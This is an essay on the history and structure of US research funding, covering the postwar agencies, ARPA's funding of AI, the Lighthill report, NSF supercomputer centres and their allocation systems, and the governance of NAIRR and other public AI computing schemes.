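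In August 1946 Congress created the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid universities for basic research of interest to the Navy. The NSF's early history, *Historical Background of the National Science Foundation*, credits ONR with keeping basic research going when no other federal source existed. According to an early account in *Physics Today*, ONR soon had about three times as many good proposals as it could support. Around the time of the NSF's founding, it had more than 1,200 contracts in over 200 laboratories, about 90 percent of them for basic research (Gray, in *Basic research in the Office of Naval Research*).

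The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress also created in 1946, took over nuclear research and the laboratories of the Manhattan District, the Army's wartime bomb project. A 1944 law had already authorized NIH to make grants. According to *Early Years of NIH Research Grants* (Allen, 1980), NIH's director, Rolla Dyer, sat on OSRD's medical committee and agreed to take on the unfinished contracts. NIH turned them into grants at the end of 1945, according to Hektoen International (2022).

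By 1951 the NSF was far smaller than the agencies it was supposed to lead. The Navy and Manhattan District figures below are spending plans that Time magazine reported in 1946, and the NIH figure comes from the Office of NIH History.

| Funder | Research money | Compared with the NSF's first appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | $45 million planned in 1946 | 200 times |
| Manhattan District, which became the AEC | $40 million planned in 1946 | about 180 times |
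| NIH grants | just over $4 million in 1947 | about 18 times |
| NSF | $225,000 in fiscal 1951 | 1 |

These sums cover different years and kinds of work, and the NSF was only starting up, so they show little more than the order of magnitude. The total federal research and development budget was $1 billion in 1949–50, according to Blevins, and the NSF's first appropriation was about 0.02 percent of that.

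The five-year delay explains much of this, but probably not all of it. NIH got its authority before Bush wrote his report, and in 1945 the Army told Congress that an independent agency might weaken its influence over weapons decisions. If Congress had passed a bill that year, the foundation would have started with more money and fewer rivals, but the armed services would probably have kept some research of their own.

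### The case for several funders

Suppose each funder rejects 60 percent of good proposals. If a good proposal can go to three funders who judge independently, the chance that all three reject it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. With several agencies, a bad policy at one also affects only that agency's share of a field.

Having several funders also lets scientists avoid a difficult one. *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (Wang, 1995) describes how Stanford sent its proposal for a two-mile-long particle accelerator to the Defense Department, the AEC and the NSF at the same time in April 1957, on the advice of the agencies' own staff. The Stanford physicists privately preferred the Navy's office because it gave universities more autonomy, while scientists complained of the AEC's micromanagement and red tape.

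The AEC's policy was to build new accelerators only at its existing national laboratories. If the AEC had been the only funding agency, Stanford would probably have had to get that policy changed before anyone considered the merits of its proposal. Instead, the President's science advisers suggested that the three agencies share the cost, and in March 1958 the Defense Department put up $3 million to start. The AEC refused to share the cost but offered to pay for the whole machine. Wang describes its later moves as attempts to pre-empt its rivals. Competition seems to have helped, though the advisers' strong endorsement of the machine also put pressure on the AEC.

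### The case against

The same episode shows a drawback of having several funders. The accelerator would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run, and neither the Navy's office nor the NSF could afford it without the AEC. The AEC could therefore effectively veto the proposal, even though three agencies could receive it. By late 1957 the proposal had stalled, and two years passed between Stanford's application and President Eisenhower's announcement that he would ask Congress for the money. The AEC asked the White House for a national policy on high-energy physics because no agency was responsible for making one.

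In the early 1950s, officials at the Bureau of the Budget, which managed spending for the President, worried that basic research programmes were multiplying across the government. They wanted the new NSF to evaluate all of them and eliminate duplication. Alan Waterman, the NSF's first director, declined. He and the board argued that the NSF had no legal authority over other agencies. Waterman, who had been chief scientist at the Navy's research office, also believed that science policy had to grow out of experience and could not arrive "ready-made". His caution was understandable, since the NSF had only a few hundred thousand dollars and was in no position to discipline the Pentagon. But the NSF Act had given the foundation policy and evaluation duties, and nobody else took them up.

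Duplication is the weakest objection to having several agencies. Two laboratories working on the same problem may check each other or try different methods, and an official can't easily tell that from waste. Gaps in funding do more harm. An agency with a mission pays for research that serves it, so a field that serves no agency's mission may find no sponsor. Astronomers without access to a leading university's telescope were in this position until the NSF began paying for national observatories in fiscal 1956. The year before, the NSF's board had decided to support large facilities only where money was "not readily available from other sources". This made the NSF responsible for filling gaps, though it had only a small fraction of federal research money.

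### Did military money distort physics?

The most serious criticism of the postwar arrangement is that its several funders amounted to one, because most were preparing for the same war. According to the historian Paul Forman's figures, cited in *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020), the military supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954.

Forman argued in 1987 that military funding changed physics itself. In his view physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy". They chose their own problems, but from a range that military sponsors had shaped, and American society used them far more than they used it. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 in *Cold war and hot physics*, arguing that physics flourished under defence agencies and grew more diverse, both in particle physics and in fields closer to weapons, such as microelectronics. On his account, most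 physicists welcomed the connection to the military, especially once the Korean War had begun.

Forman and Kevles agree about who funded postwar physics but disagree about what it would have looked like otherwise, which can't be settled with budget data. "Distortion" implies an undistorted physics to compare it with, but a smaller, poorer physics under civilian patrons would have had biases too. Kevles's claim that physicists were content doesn't answer Forman, because people with an illusion of autonomy would also be content.

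Later research partly supports both Kevles and Forman. Physics Today's *Cold War science* cites work by Benjamin Wilson, who traces the field of nonlinear optics to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. Kevles would expect a new branch of physics to emerge, and Forman would expect it to come from a military plan. The same article reports that half of the Navy office's research and development money went to nonmilitary research. Particle physics is harder for Forman to explain, because Stanford's proposal justified the accelerator almost entirely by its value to physics. But the accelerator's sponsors defended such spending to Congress as a way to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, so the Cold War determined how much physicists could spend even where it didn't determine what they studied.

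The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Forman's claim. Military patronage probably shifted effort towards some fields, but it did not turn academic physics into weapons research. It also left physics vulnerable to any change in Pentagon priorities.

### ARPA and the first AI laboratories

Artificial intelligence research began with several small sponsors and then came to depend on one, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes. The Rockefeller Foundation, despite its officers' scepticism, paid $7,500 towards the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. The Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky got started with an informal promise of "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" from a military-funded laboratory.

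IBM had helped to launch the field too, but around 1960 an internal report argued against broad support for AI, and the company's interest cooled. The work continued elsewhere because other sponsors did not share IBM's judgment. This is a small example of how having several funders can give research a second chance.

In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. The office chose a few groups without a formal competition and gave them large sums for broad programmes. The groups did not have to promise particular results. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, received $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) became the other main centres. ARPA's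 approach resembled institutional funding, except that the money went to a laboratory rather than to a university president.

Scientists could follow a problem wherever it led, and the National Research Council calls the result a golden age. The same office's money also helped produce computer graphics, the sharing of one computer among many users, and the Internet. But this was the kind of arrangement that Truman had worried about in 1947. Licklider had taught at MIT, sent it a great deal of government money, and then returned there to run Project MAC. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford.

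### The Mansfield Amendment and the reviews

ARPA tightened its terms from 1969, when Lawrence Roberts became head of its computing office and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. Officials then had to justify AI by name to the Pentagon and Congress.

In the same year, at the height of protest against the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which let the Defense Department support basic research only where the work had a "direct and apparent" military use. Glickman's *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* calls the amendment short-lived, while Communications of the ACM dates the ban on ARPA's funding of work without a direct military link to 1973. Either way, managers now saw a laboratory's freedom as a legal problem. Mansfield's supporters wanted less military influence over universities, but the rule increased that influence on work that still depended on the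 Pentagon, because the projects that survived had to be more military than before.

George Heilmeier, who directed ARPA from 1975 to 1977, pressed for results with short-term applications. Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science fell to a two-decade low in 1975, but the National Research Council found that ARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly diminished, although the agency demanded interim reports and more tangible results. SRI fared worse because it had committed itself to robotics, and ARPA moved money out of that field.

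### The Lighthill report

Britain had one main funder of university science, the Science Research Council. In September 1971 its head, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for work on fluid dynamics, who then surveyed AI for the council. Lighthill claimed no earlier acquaintance with AI (McCarthy, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*). He spent 39 working days on the survey and listed about fifty people he had consulted.

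Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as machines for industry, and of using computers to study the brain. He objected to the work meant to connect the two, which tried to build generally intelligent machines and robots. He submitted the survey in 1972, and the council published it with four responses as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Roger Needham, a computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill, but Donald Michie, who led the largest British AI group, at Edinburgh, thought Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too hastily.

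Deep cuts followed, and British AI research slowed dramatically. The slowdown is usually blamed on one report, by Lighthill. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer, although he appeared to be independent. Agar also thinks Lighthill needed little steering, because throughout his career he had believed that the best research stays close to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. Communications of the ACM goes further, saying that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

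If the council had already turned against Edinburgh, some cuts there would probably have come without Lighthill's report. Other departments at Edinburgh also resented the laboratory's publicity and light teaching load, and Lighthill later claimed that internal quarrels had driven away two of its leading scientists. The report probably turned doubts about one laboratory into doubts about a whole approach. Researchers elsewhere in Britain then had few alternatives to applying to the council that had just published those doubts.

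Opinion was still divided a decade later. In 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill replied that the reorganisation after the report had helped AI there flourish.

### How much did these decisions change in America?

The National Research Council says Lighthill's report also contributed to changes in the United States. In its account, the report led the Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, which raised some of the same questions, and the two reviews pushed ARPA towards work with a defined mission. But according to Communications of the ACM, the report coincided with broader changes in American science funding, and its effect on other countries remains unclear.

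ARPA would probably have demanded more practical work in the 1970s even without the Lighthill report. Roberts had tightened ARPA's programme and Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment years before Lighthill finished the report, and mathematics suffered along with computing. The report may have affected which projects lost funding, with robotics the most likely case.

American AI did not shrink either. Membership of SIGART, the main professional group for AI researchers, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, while the computing society it belonged to grew much more slowly. Membership measures interest, not money or freedom, so the famous laboratories could still have had hard times. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests that scientists from those laboratories wrote most of the memoirs and so made a local setback look like a general one.

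Concentrated funding may have done more damage through enthusiasm. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, which planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and fast computers. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and DARPA supplied 68 percent of the 1988 total. Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Contractors missed prominent milestones, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. A Communications of the ACM article calls this the start of the real "AI winter", a slump that lasted two decades.

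### Correlated mistakes

In Britain, no other agency could correct one council's mistake. Having more agencies would not have helped if they had all relied on the same judgment, as American funders of machine translation did. The Defense Department, the NSF and the CIA jointly sponsored a panel, ALPAC, to assess research in the field. American funding largely stopped after the panel's damning report in 1966.

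The earlier arithmetic can show how much this matters. Suppose again that each funder wrongly rejects a good proposal with probability *p*, and that in a share *c* of cases all of them follow the same judgment. In the remaining cases they judge independently. With *n* funders, the chance that all of them reject the proposal is:

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*

With *p* at 60 percent and three funders, the chance is 22 percent if they never share a judgment, 41 percent if they do so half the time, and 60 percent if they always do, which is no better than having one funder. Even with ten funders, the chance is still just over 30 percent if they share a judgment half the time. Making the existing funders more independent would therefore often help more than adding another.

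Agencies with separate names and budgets may still consult the same reviewers or answer to the same superior, so they aren't necessarily independent. The Mansfield Amendment restricted every defence funder at once but left the NSF and NIH alone. The budget office's proposed grant rule of 2026 would also apply to civilian agencies. A single agency can create some independence internally by letting separate panels or programme managers spend money without each other's consent, although one director can still overrule or abolish them.

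Having several funders also gives bad ideas more chances. If each of three independent funders backs a weak proposal 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one funds it is 27 percent. That risk is reasonable when projects are cheap and a success is worth far more than a failure costs, but not when the project is an expensive machine. Splitting a fixed budget among several agencies may also leave none of them able to fund such a machine, as the Navy's office and the NSF found with Stanford's accelerator.

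The history of AI can't show how often a second funder would have been right. Some later successes in AI and machine translation used methods that the critics of the time had not been judging, and the cuts may have freed people to try them. Those successes therefore don't necessarily mean that rejecting the earlier work was a mistake. According to the summary of *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), AI became more pluralistic once researchers lost faith in the dominant approaches. Historians also have much less reason to study fields that lost their funding in the same years and would never have produced anything.

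## How have researchers shared supercomputers?

In 1957 only the Atomic Energy Commission could afford Stanford's accelerator. Similarly, few American universities in the early 1980s could afford a supercomputer, one of the fastest scientific computers available at the time, and few scientists needed one all year. The NSF paid for a few machines and let researchers anywhere in the country apply for time on them. Public AI computing schemes work in much the same way, so the NSF program is their closest precedent.

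### The shortage of the early 1980s

The federal government paid generously for university computing in the 1950s and 1960s, then cut back. The NSF ended its campus computing programme in 1972. At about the same time IBM, under pressure from competitors and the Justice Department, stopped giving universities large discounts. As a result, according to *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982), no American campus installed the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, though researchers at several foreign universities could use it. By 1982 only two American universities, Minnesota and Colorado State, had a supercomputer.

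The nuclear weapons laboratories, NASA and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) all had supercomputers, but each used them for its own mission. Ownership and priorities were distributed among agencies, and none focused on serving university researchers such as chemists. The machines at Minnesota and Colorado State had unused time even though leading scientists were asking for access, which Lax took as a sign that the country had no plan. A few companies also sold time, but researchers bought little of it because they lacked the money, considered it expensive and had poor network connections.

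Peter Lax, a mathematician and member of the National Science Board, also explained why project grants had not solved the problem. A scientist with a grant has to choose between spending it on machine time and spending it on, say, another assistant. Most will reasonably choose the assistant, so nobody collects enough money to buy the machine.

Lax's panel outlined three ways to provide access, all of which depended on a national network:

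- add capacity and staff at existing centres, which would be quickest and perhaps cheapest
- put supercomputers in government laboratories that lacked them, and open these to outsiders
- set up new regional centres at universities

The panel left open who should pay and who should allocate the time. Its members also had the kind of interests that had worried Truman in 1947. Kenneth Wilson, a physicist at Cornell, sat on the panel, and Larry Smarr of the University of Illinois contributed a paper on the "supercomputer famine". Both universities won centres three years later. But the shortage was real, as anyone could confirm from Lax's inventory of machines, and the NSF invited proposals before it picked the sites.

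### Five centres and a network

The NSF started with the quickest option, which was to buy time on existing machines. It did this between September 1984 and October 1986, and scientists connected from basic terminals over dial-up lines, according to the papers of the computer engineer Gordon Bell at the Computer History Museum (2017). Bement, Kollman and colleagues (1995), in *Report of the Task Force on the Future of the NSF Supercomputer Centers Program*, count more than 5,000 hours for over 200 projects at 80 institutions. The NSF owned none of the machines in this phase. It divided the hours among its research directorates, so the people who funded a field also allocated its computer time.

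Meanwhile the NSF was choosing sites for its own centres. It asked Congress for $20 million for fiscal 1985, and Congress gave it $41.46 million, partly so that it could open more centres sooner. *Megabucks for megaflops* (Lytel, 1985) reported that the first four, at Cornell, Illinois, Princeton and San Diego, were to share $200 million. Pittsburgh followed in 1986.

None of the five centres was in a state that then belonged to EPSCoR. This mattered less than it would have if the NSF had been awarding grants, because scientists can use a distant computer if the connection is good enough. In 1986 the NSF linked the centres with a network, NSFNET, whose lines carried 56,000 bits a second. At that speed a one-gigabyte file would take about 40 hours to transfer, even with no other traffic. The lines that replaced them in 1988 carried about 1.5 million bits a second, which would have cut the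 time to an hour and a half. NSFNET became the backbone of the early Internet, and the NSF handed it over to commercial operators in the 1990s. Gallo (2008) argues in *Speaking of Science* that building infrastructure on campuses also gave the NSF a constituency to defend the agency, much as EPSCoR may have done.

Under the centres, control over computer time was more distributed than in the first phase, while oversight was more central. Each university ran its own machine, and each centre set up its own board of experts to award time. The NSF picked the sites and decided whether to renew them. It had encouraged Princeton's John von Neumann Center in a risky plan to rely on a new computer from a company called ETA. When ETA failed, the NSF reviewed the centre, found other serious problems and did not renew it. The other four centres survived, which is some evidence for letting several centres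 make different choices.

In 1986 the NSF moved the programme from the director's office into a new directorate for computer science. According to Bell's notes, computer scientists had no interest in scientific computing at the time, and funding the centres was contentious. The main users were physicists, chemists and engineers, whose own directorates did not pay for the machines.

In its fiscal 1988 appropriation, Congress recommended $1.5 million for computing that the national centres could not provide, and wanted every research directorate involved. An NSF award record shows that program directors had about six weeks to send in requests. All 23 requests were for the same machine, a Cray-2 at the Minnesota Supercomputer Center, and together they exceeded the money available.

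### From separate centres to a shared system

As the centres developed their own specialities, the NSF and its advisers worried that the programme would fragment. In response, the centres formed a "MetaCenter" in the early 1990s. Each centre still ran its own operations, but they shared resources and made some allocations centrally through a joint procedure.

In 1994 the National Science Board extended the four centres for only two years, and the NSF appointed a task force under Edward Hayes of Ohio State University to decide what should follow. Its members, Bement and colleagues, considered five options: keeping the centres much as they were, tying them more closely to campus and state facilities, merging them into one partnership, assigning each a scientific discipline, and closing the programme. None of their witnesses wanted disciplinary centres. The members recommended a new competition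 for a few "leading-edge sites", each with smaller partners. They expected fewer leading sites unless the budget grew, because splitting a fixed budget four ways would have left each centre with a weaker machine.

The NSF followed most of this advice. In 1997 it replaced the four centres with two partnerships, led by Illinois and San Diego, and ended its core support for Cornell and Pittsburgh. This left the operation of the largest machines more concentrated than at any time since 1985. Pittsburgh still won a competition for a new machine in 2000, which suggests that a centre can keep its staff after losing its main grant if other money is available.

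Over the next two decades the NSF separated the machines from the system for sharing them:

- TeraGrid, from 2001, joined machines at Illinois, San Diego, Argonne National Laboratory and Caltech over a fast dedicated network, and later grew to eleven sites. Operation became more distributed, while allocation moved towards a single national process.
- XSEDE took over in 2011. One consortium, led from Illinois, handled applications, accounts, training and user support for machines that universities ran under separate NSF awards. Allocation was now as central as it has ever been.
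- ACCESS replaced XSEDE in 2022. Researchers still apply through one national system, but the NSF split the supporting work among several teams with their own awards, so that no single consortium runs all of it.

The NSF kept oversight throughout. The lasting change was that allocation moved from the individual centres to a national system, although many institutions still held the machines.

### From request to computing time

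Under ACCESS a request goes through these steps:

1. A researcher at an American institution chooses one of four levels. When ACCESS opened, the lowest level, Explore, offered up to 400,000 credits for a short description of the work. Discover offered 1.5 million for a one-page proposal and Accelerate 3 million for a three-page one. The top level, Maximize, had no fixed ceiling but required up to ten pages.
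2. Staff check the smaller requests. Expert reviewers judge the larger ones, and a panel considers Maximize requests twice a year.
3. The successful applicant receives credits, which are not yet tied to a machine.
4. The researcher exchanges credits for time on a particular machine at a published rate, and the university that runs it confirms that it has room.
5. The researcher submits jobs, which wait in a queue. Nobody pays for the time.

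The lowest level matters most to newcomers, because a graduate student can get started without a grant or a long application.

The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's laboratories, shares its largest machines differently. Its leadership computing centres at Argonne and Oak Ridge give most of their computing time to a few very large projects through a programme called INCITE. Researchers from universities, companies or other countries can apply once a year and need no grant from the department. The centres' staff check whether the applicant's software can use thousands of processors at once, outside scientists judge the research, and the two centres then make the awards. In a second programme, ALCC, officials at the department's headquarters choose the projects with advice from reviewers, favouring work on energy and other departmental priorities.

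| Route at Argonne and Oak Ridge | Who decides | Usual share of time |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | The two centres jointly, after outside review | 60 percent |
| ALCC | The department's headquarters | 20 to 30 percent |
| Director's discretion | The head of each centre | 10 to 20 percent |

The split means that three separate decision-makers allocate time on one machine. Applicants rejected by the INCITE reviewers can try the other two, and a centre can use the director's share to help people prepare their software for a larger request. At the department's other big centre, in Berkeley, programme managers for each field of science allocate about 80 percent of the time. Allocation can therefore be distributed even when a single department owns all the machines.

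Demand has exceeded supply in all these systems. Bement and colleagues found in 1995 that requests to the NSF centres were at least twice the available time, and that the unmet share was growing. INCITE applicants have typically asked for two to three times what it can give. These ratios probably overstate the need somewhat, because researchers don't pay for the time and have reason to ask for more if they expect their requests to be cut. But researchers filled new machines soon after the centres installed them, so inflated requests don't fully explain the shortage.

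### Committees or vouchers?

The NSF's allocation committees drew two complaints in the 1990s. One was that their members came from many disciplines, so a chemist's request might be judged by people who knew little chemistry. The other was "double jeopardy", because researchers had to win a grant for the science and then win computer time to carry it out. With a 30 percent chance of the grant and, say, a 50 percent chance of the computer time, only 15 percent of researchers would get both.

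The committees said in their defence that they judged an applicant's computing methods and the amount of time requested, and relied on the grant reviewers to judge the science. The task force thought this acceptable for the time being, partly because few NSF program directors then knew enough about computing to judge the methods. It also traced 320 leaders of substantial projects at the centres, who held 1,245 NSF grants between them. Reviewers had scored their proposals about the same as a random sample of all NSF grants. This shows that the centres were not serving weak scientists, but not whether the committees chose the best uses of the machines.

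Turnover was also high, so a fixed group of insiders was evidently not holding on to the computer time. None of the 24 largest projects in fiscal 1995 had been in the large category three years earlier. The same laboratories may have come back under new projects, but even when the task force grouped projects by the professor in charge, more than two-thirds of the top 50 were new.

Some critics wanted to replace the committees with vouchers, which they called "green stamps". The NSF would issue stamps worth the centres' total capacity and divide them among its research directorates. Program directors would attach stamps to grants, and scientists would spend them at whichever centre served them best. This would end double jeopardy and make the centres compete. The task force liked these aims but feared that if the stamps were ever converted to cash, researchers would spend it on students and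 travel, and the combined budget that bought the big machines would gradually disappear. Lax had described the same problem thirteen years earlier.

ACCESS credits resemble green stamps but avoid that danger, because nobody can spend them on anything else and they do not determine any centre's budget. For the same reason, they put less pressure on a badly run centre than stamps would have.

### The pyramid

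In 1993 a panel under the physicist Lewis Branscomb pictured the country's computing as a pyramid, with a great many small machines at the bottom and a few very powerful ones at the top. Bement and colleagues gave each level an annual cost, in 1995 dollars:

| Level | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| National leadership centres | More than $10 million |
| State, regional and university centres | $2 million to $10 million |
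| Departments and research groups | $100,000 to $2 million |
| Individual workstations | Less than $100,000 |

The idea is to run each job at the lowest level that can handle it, which leaves the expensive machines free for work that can't run anywhere else. Use of the NSF centres was concentrated in this way. About 8 percent of users took 80 percent of the time, so the average heavy user consumed 46 times as much as the average for other users. The task force approved of this because it thought that the national centres existed for work at the frontier and that beginners should use smaller machines nearer home.

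Starting locally works well for a scientist whose university has a decent cluster. At a small college without one, the lower levels of the pyramid may be missing, and being told to start locally amounts to a refusal. The task force found no agreement in the old dispute over whether to concentrate money or spread it. It hoped the network would satisfy both sides by letting each job run wherever it fitted best. Remote access removes the need to live near a machine, but it doesn't supply the local staff who help newcomers adapt software and write convincing requests. Those people tend to work at universities that already have computers.

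Each level of the pyramid also needs funding. In the early 1990s the NSF's core agreements covered only about half of the centres' budgets. Computer vendors were the next largest contributors, through discounts, equipment and staff worth 34 to 57 percent of what the NSF gave. These contributions varied widely from year to year. Bement and colleagues advised the NSF to provide at least half of the total to keep control of the programme's purpose. They also asked other federal agencies to share the cost, but found them unwilling to make long commitments while their budgets were uncertain.

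Twenty-one years later, the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF Advanced Computing Infrastructure to Support U.S. Science and Engineering* (2016) made a similar request, advising the NSF to explore partnerships with other agencies that run advanced computers. This was reasonable, since the NSF's machines also served scientists whose grants came from NIH and the Department of Energy. The National Academies committee wanted most of the NSF's computing money to go to machines in everyday scientific use, and saw some role for commercial cloud services.

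In 2024 the NSF asked the National Academies for a new study of, among other things, whether it should keep managing its computers by scale, along the lines of Branscomb's pyramid. Daniel Reed, a computer scientist, chaired the committee, which presented its findings in November 2026 as *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*. "Cyberinfrastructure" covers computers, data storage, networks and software. The committee found that the number of researchers who rely on these and the price of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. It called for "whole-of-nation" partnerships with other agencies and vendors, and for giving cyberinfrastructure a higher place within the NSF. It also wanted the NSF to concentrate on what students and researchers need most and cannot get from their own institutions.

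Under that last recommendation, as in the pyramid, the national agency supplies what campuses can't. But what it supplies depends on what an institution lacks rather than on the size of a machine, and for a poor college that could include quite modest equipment. The pyramid therefore still describes the range of needs reasonably well, but it is a worse guide to who should pay, because it assumes that states and universities can fund the levels below the top.

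Calls for partnerships came in 1995, 2016 and 2026. They may recur partly because every agency gains from a shared machine but none wants to depend on another's budget. Meeting the call for a higher place within the NSF would partly undo the move of 1986. In January 2026 the NSF (2026) told researchers that it was reorganising the computing directorate. The directorate's cyberinfrastructure office would stay together, but its operations and support staff would change. The office spent $249 million on about 380 awards in fiscal 2025.

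### How long a machine lasts

A telescope can be useful for decades, but a supercomputer goes out of date in a few years. In fiscal 1992 the NSF centres did 80 percent of their computing on vector machines, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once. By fiscal 1995 they did 80 percent on parallel machines, which divide a problem among many processors. An agency that provides a national supercomputer therefore has to keep paying to replace it.

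Critics in the 1990s asked why scientists shouldn't just wait for faster workstations, which were catching up with old supercomputers. Bement and colleagues repeated an earlier National Research Council committee's answer that the fastest computer is a "time machine" that lets people solve problems today that they would otherwise solve years later. Bement and colleagues admitted that the value of those years is hard to measure.

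Supercomputers' short lives also make it hard to decide how often to hold competitions. Frequent competitions let the NSF move to better equipment and operators, but they break up a centre's staff, the part that is hardest to replace. The task force settled on five-year awards that the NSF could extend once, for another five years, without a full competition. The National Academies pointed out in 2016 that the NSF's machines also don't last long enough for the leaders of its big scientific instruments to plan around them, so those projects budget for their own computing.

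The NSF's newest machine partly addresses this. The NSF funds the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin leads, from its account for major construction projects rather than from its cyberinfrastructure office's budget. Dan Stanzione, the centre's director, described it as an investment on the same timescale as other large scientific instruments. Its supercomputer, Horizon, was due to start work in 2026. The NSF expected it to run simulations ten times as fast as its predecessor, Frontera, and AI work more than a hundred times as fast, because it has many more accelerators. The centres at Illinois, Pittsburgh and San Diego and a group of historically Black colleges in Atlanta are partners in the project. Operation of the top machine is thus more concentrated than under TeraGrid, but reviewers will still award time to scientists nationwide.

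A long commitment to a site protects it only as long as the government wants to keep it. In February 2026 the NSF announced that it would hand a supercomputing centre in Wyoming to another operator (Bravender, 2026, *Science agency to ditch supercomputing center*). The centre belongs to NCAR, which the Trump administration had said in December it was "breaking up". The administration was targeting NCAR rather than the supercomputer, but the supercomputer's users depended on NCAR.

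Replacing supercomputers is also getting more expensive. StoreHub (2026), a project on data storage research, found that memory and storage prices rose faster in 2025 and 2026 than ever before, widening the gap between the systems academics can afford and those at the frontier. American universities fell behind in the 1980s because the government had stopped buying them supercomputers, but now they could fall behind even if it buys as much as before.

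## Who controls public AI computing in the United States?

The NSF paid for the supercomputers that American researchers shared in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2026 it made one large award for AI computing and invited applications for others. The money pays for staff, training and a website but cannot buy the computers that researchers will use, which the NSF expects companies, states, universities and other agencies to supply. The Department of Energy has a much larger program, which runs mainly on computers at its own laboratories.

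Three federal schemes matter most:

- The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers across the country access to computing, data and AI models that agencies and companies contribute.
- The NSF's State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs will be consortia of universities and their partners that raise money for their own computing. The first applications were due on 4 November 2026.
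- The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission applies AI to a list of scientific problems that the government chooses.

| Decision | NAIRR | NSF hubs | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Each agency, university or company keeps its own machines | Consortium members or cloud companies | The Department of Energy for its laboratories' machines, companies for theirs |
| Operation | The owners run the machines; San Diego and Texas run the shared services | The consortium or a cloud company | Mostly the national laboratories |
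| Allocation | Teams that the NSF funds review requests nationally; companies help allocate what they donate | Each consortium, by its own rules | The Department of Energy, largely through competitions for projects |
| Priorities | The NSF, with advice from other agencies | Each consortium, within the NSF's terms | The Secretary of Energy and the President's science adviser |
| Oversight | The NSF | The NSF for its grant, the consortium for the machines | The President, with Congress controlling the budget |

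NAIRR has many owners but one national office. The hubs distribute most decisions among states and regions. Genesis centralizes priorities and allocation, as OSRD did during World War II.

### The NAIRR pilot

A task force that Congress authorised in 2020 proposed the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2023, according to the findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). President Biden ordered a pilot that October, and the NSF launched it in January 2024. By September 2025 the NSF was working with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, according to its invitation to bid to run NAIRR, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The partners contribute computing time, datasets, AI models, licensed software, teaching tools and expertise.

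Researchers and teachers start at NAIRR's website, which lists the available resources. Some datasets and models are open to everyone. They submit requests for computing time and other scarce resources, and teams that the NSF supports under separate awards manage review and allocation. Private partners' technical staff also help allocate the resources those partners donated.

NAIRR connected over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR had reached about 900 in all 50 states after two and a half years. Its average growth therefore rose from about 22 a month in the first 18 months to about 42 a month in the following year. The NSF separately counts over 800 research projects.

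These figures show how many people NAIRR has served, but not how many wanted to use it. The NSF treats the pilot's growth as evidence of demand, though the number of projects also depends on how much the partners give. The task force that reviewed the NSF's supercomputer centres in 1995 had a better measure of demand because it could compare the hours researchers requested with the hours available. Congress would need the same comparison to know how much computing to buy for NAIRR.

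The NSF makes the final decisions. Other agencies sit on a steering committee that advises on strategy. Private partners have their own forum, where they compare experiences and send comments to the NSF.

### What the operations centre may pay for

In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. Frank Würthwein, who directs the San Diego centre, leads the project.

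The money can pay for a new NAIRR website, user support, training, outreach and the work of connecting datasets and models to the system. The centre also has to set up a forum for users, with an elected chair and board that are independent of the centre. The NSF ruled out three uses of the award:

- research of the centre's own
- buying or running the computers that researchers use, apart from small supporting equipment
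- competitions to choose and fund the resources that NAIRR offers

The ban on competitions addresses the kind of conflict of interest that worried Truman in 1947. San Diego and Texas both run their own supercomputers, and Texas leads the NSF's new Leadership-Class Computing Facility. If the operations centre could choose which machines NAIRR funds, it might choose its own.

The safeguard is weaker for allocation. Within a year the centre has to submit a plan for the work of the pilot's teams, which includes reviewing requests, and it may propose to keep those teams or replace them. If it replaces them, two universities with their own machines could end up handling requests to use everyone else's. The NSF would have to approve the change, so it could still keep the handling of requests separate from the running of machines.

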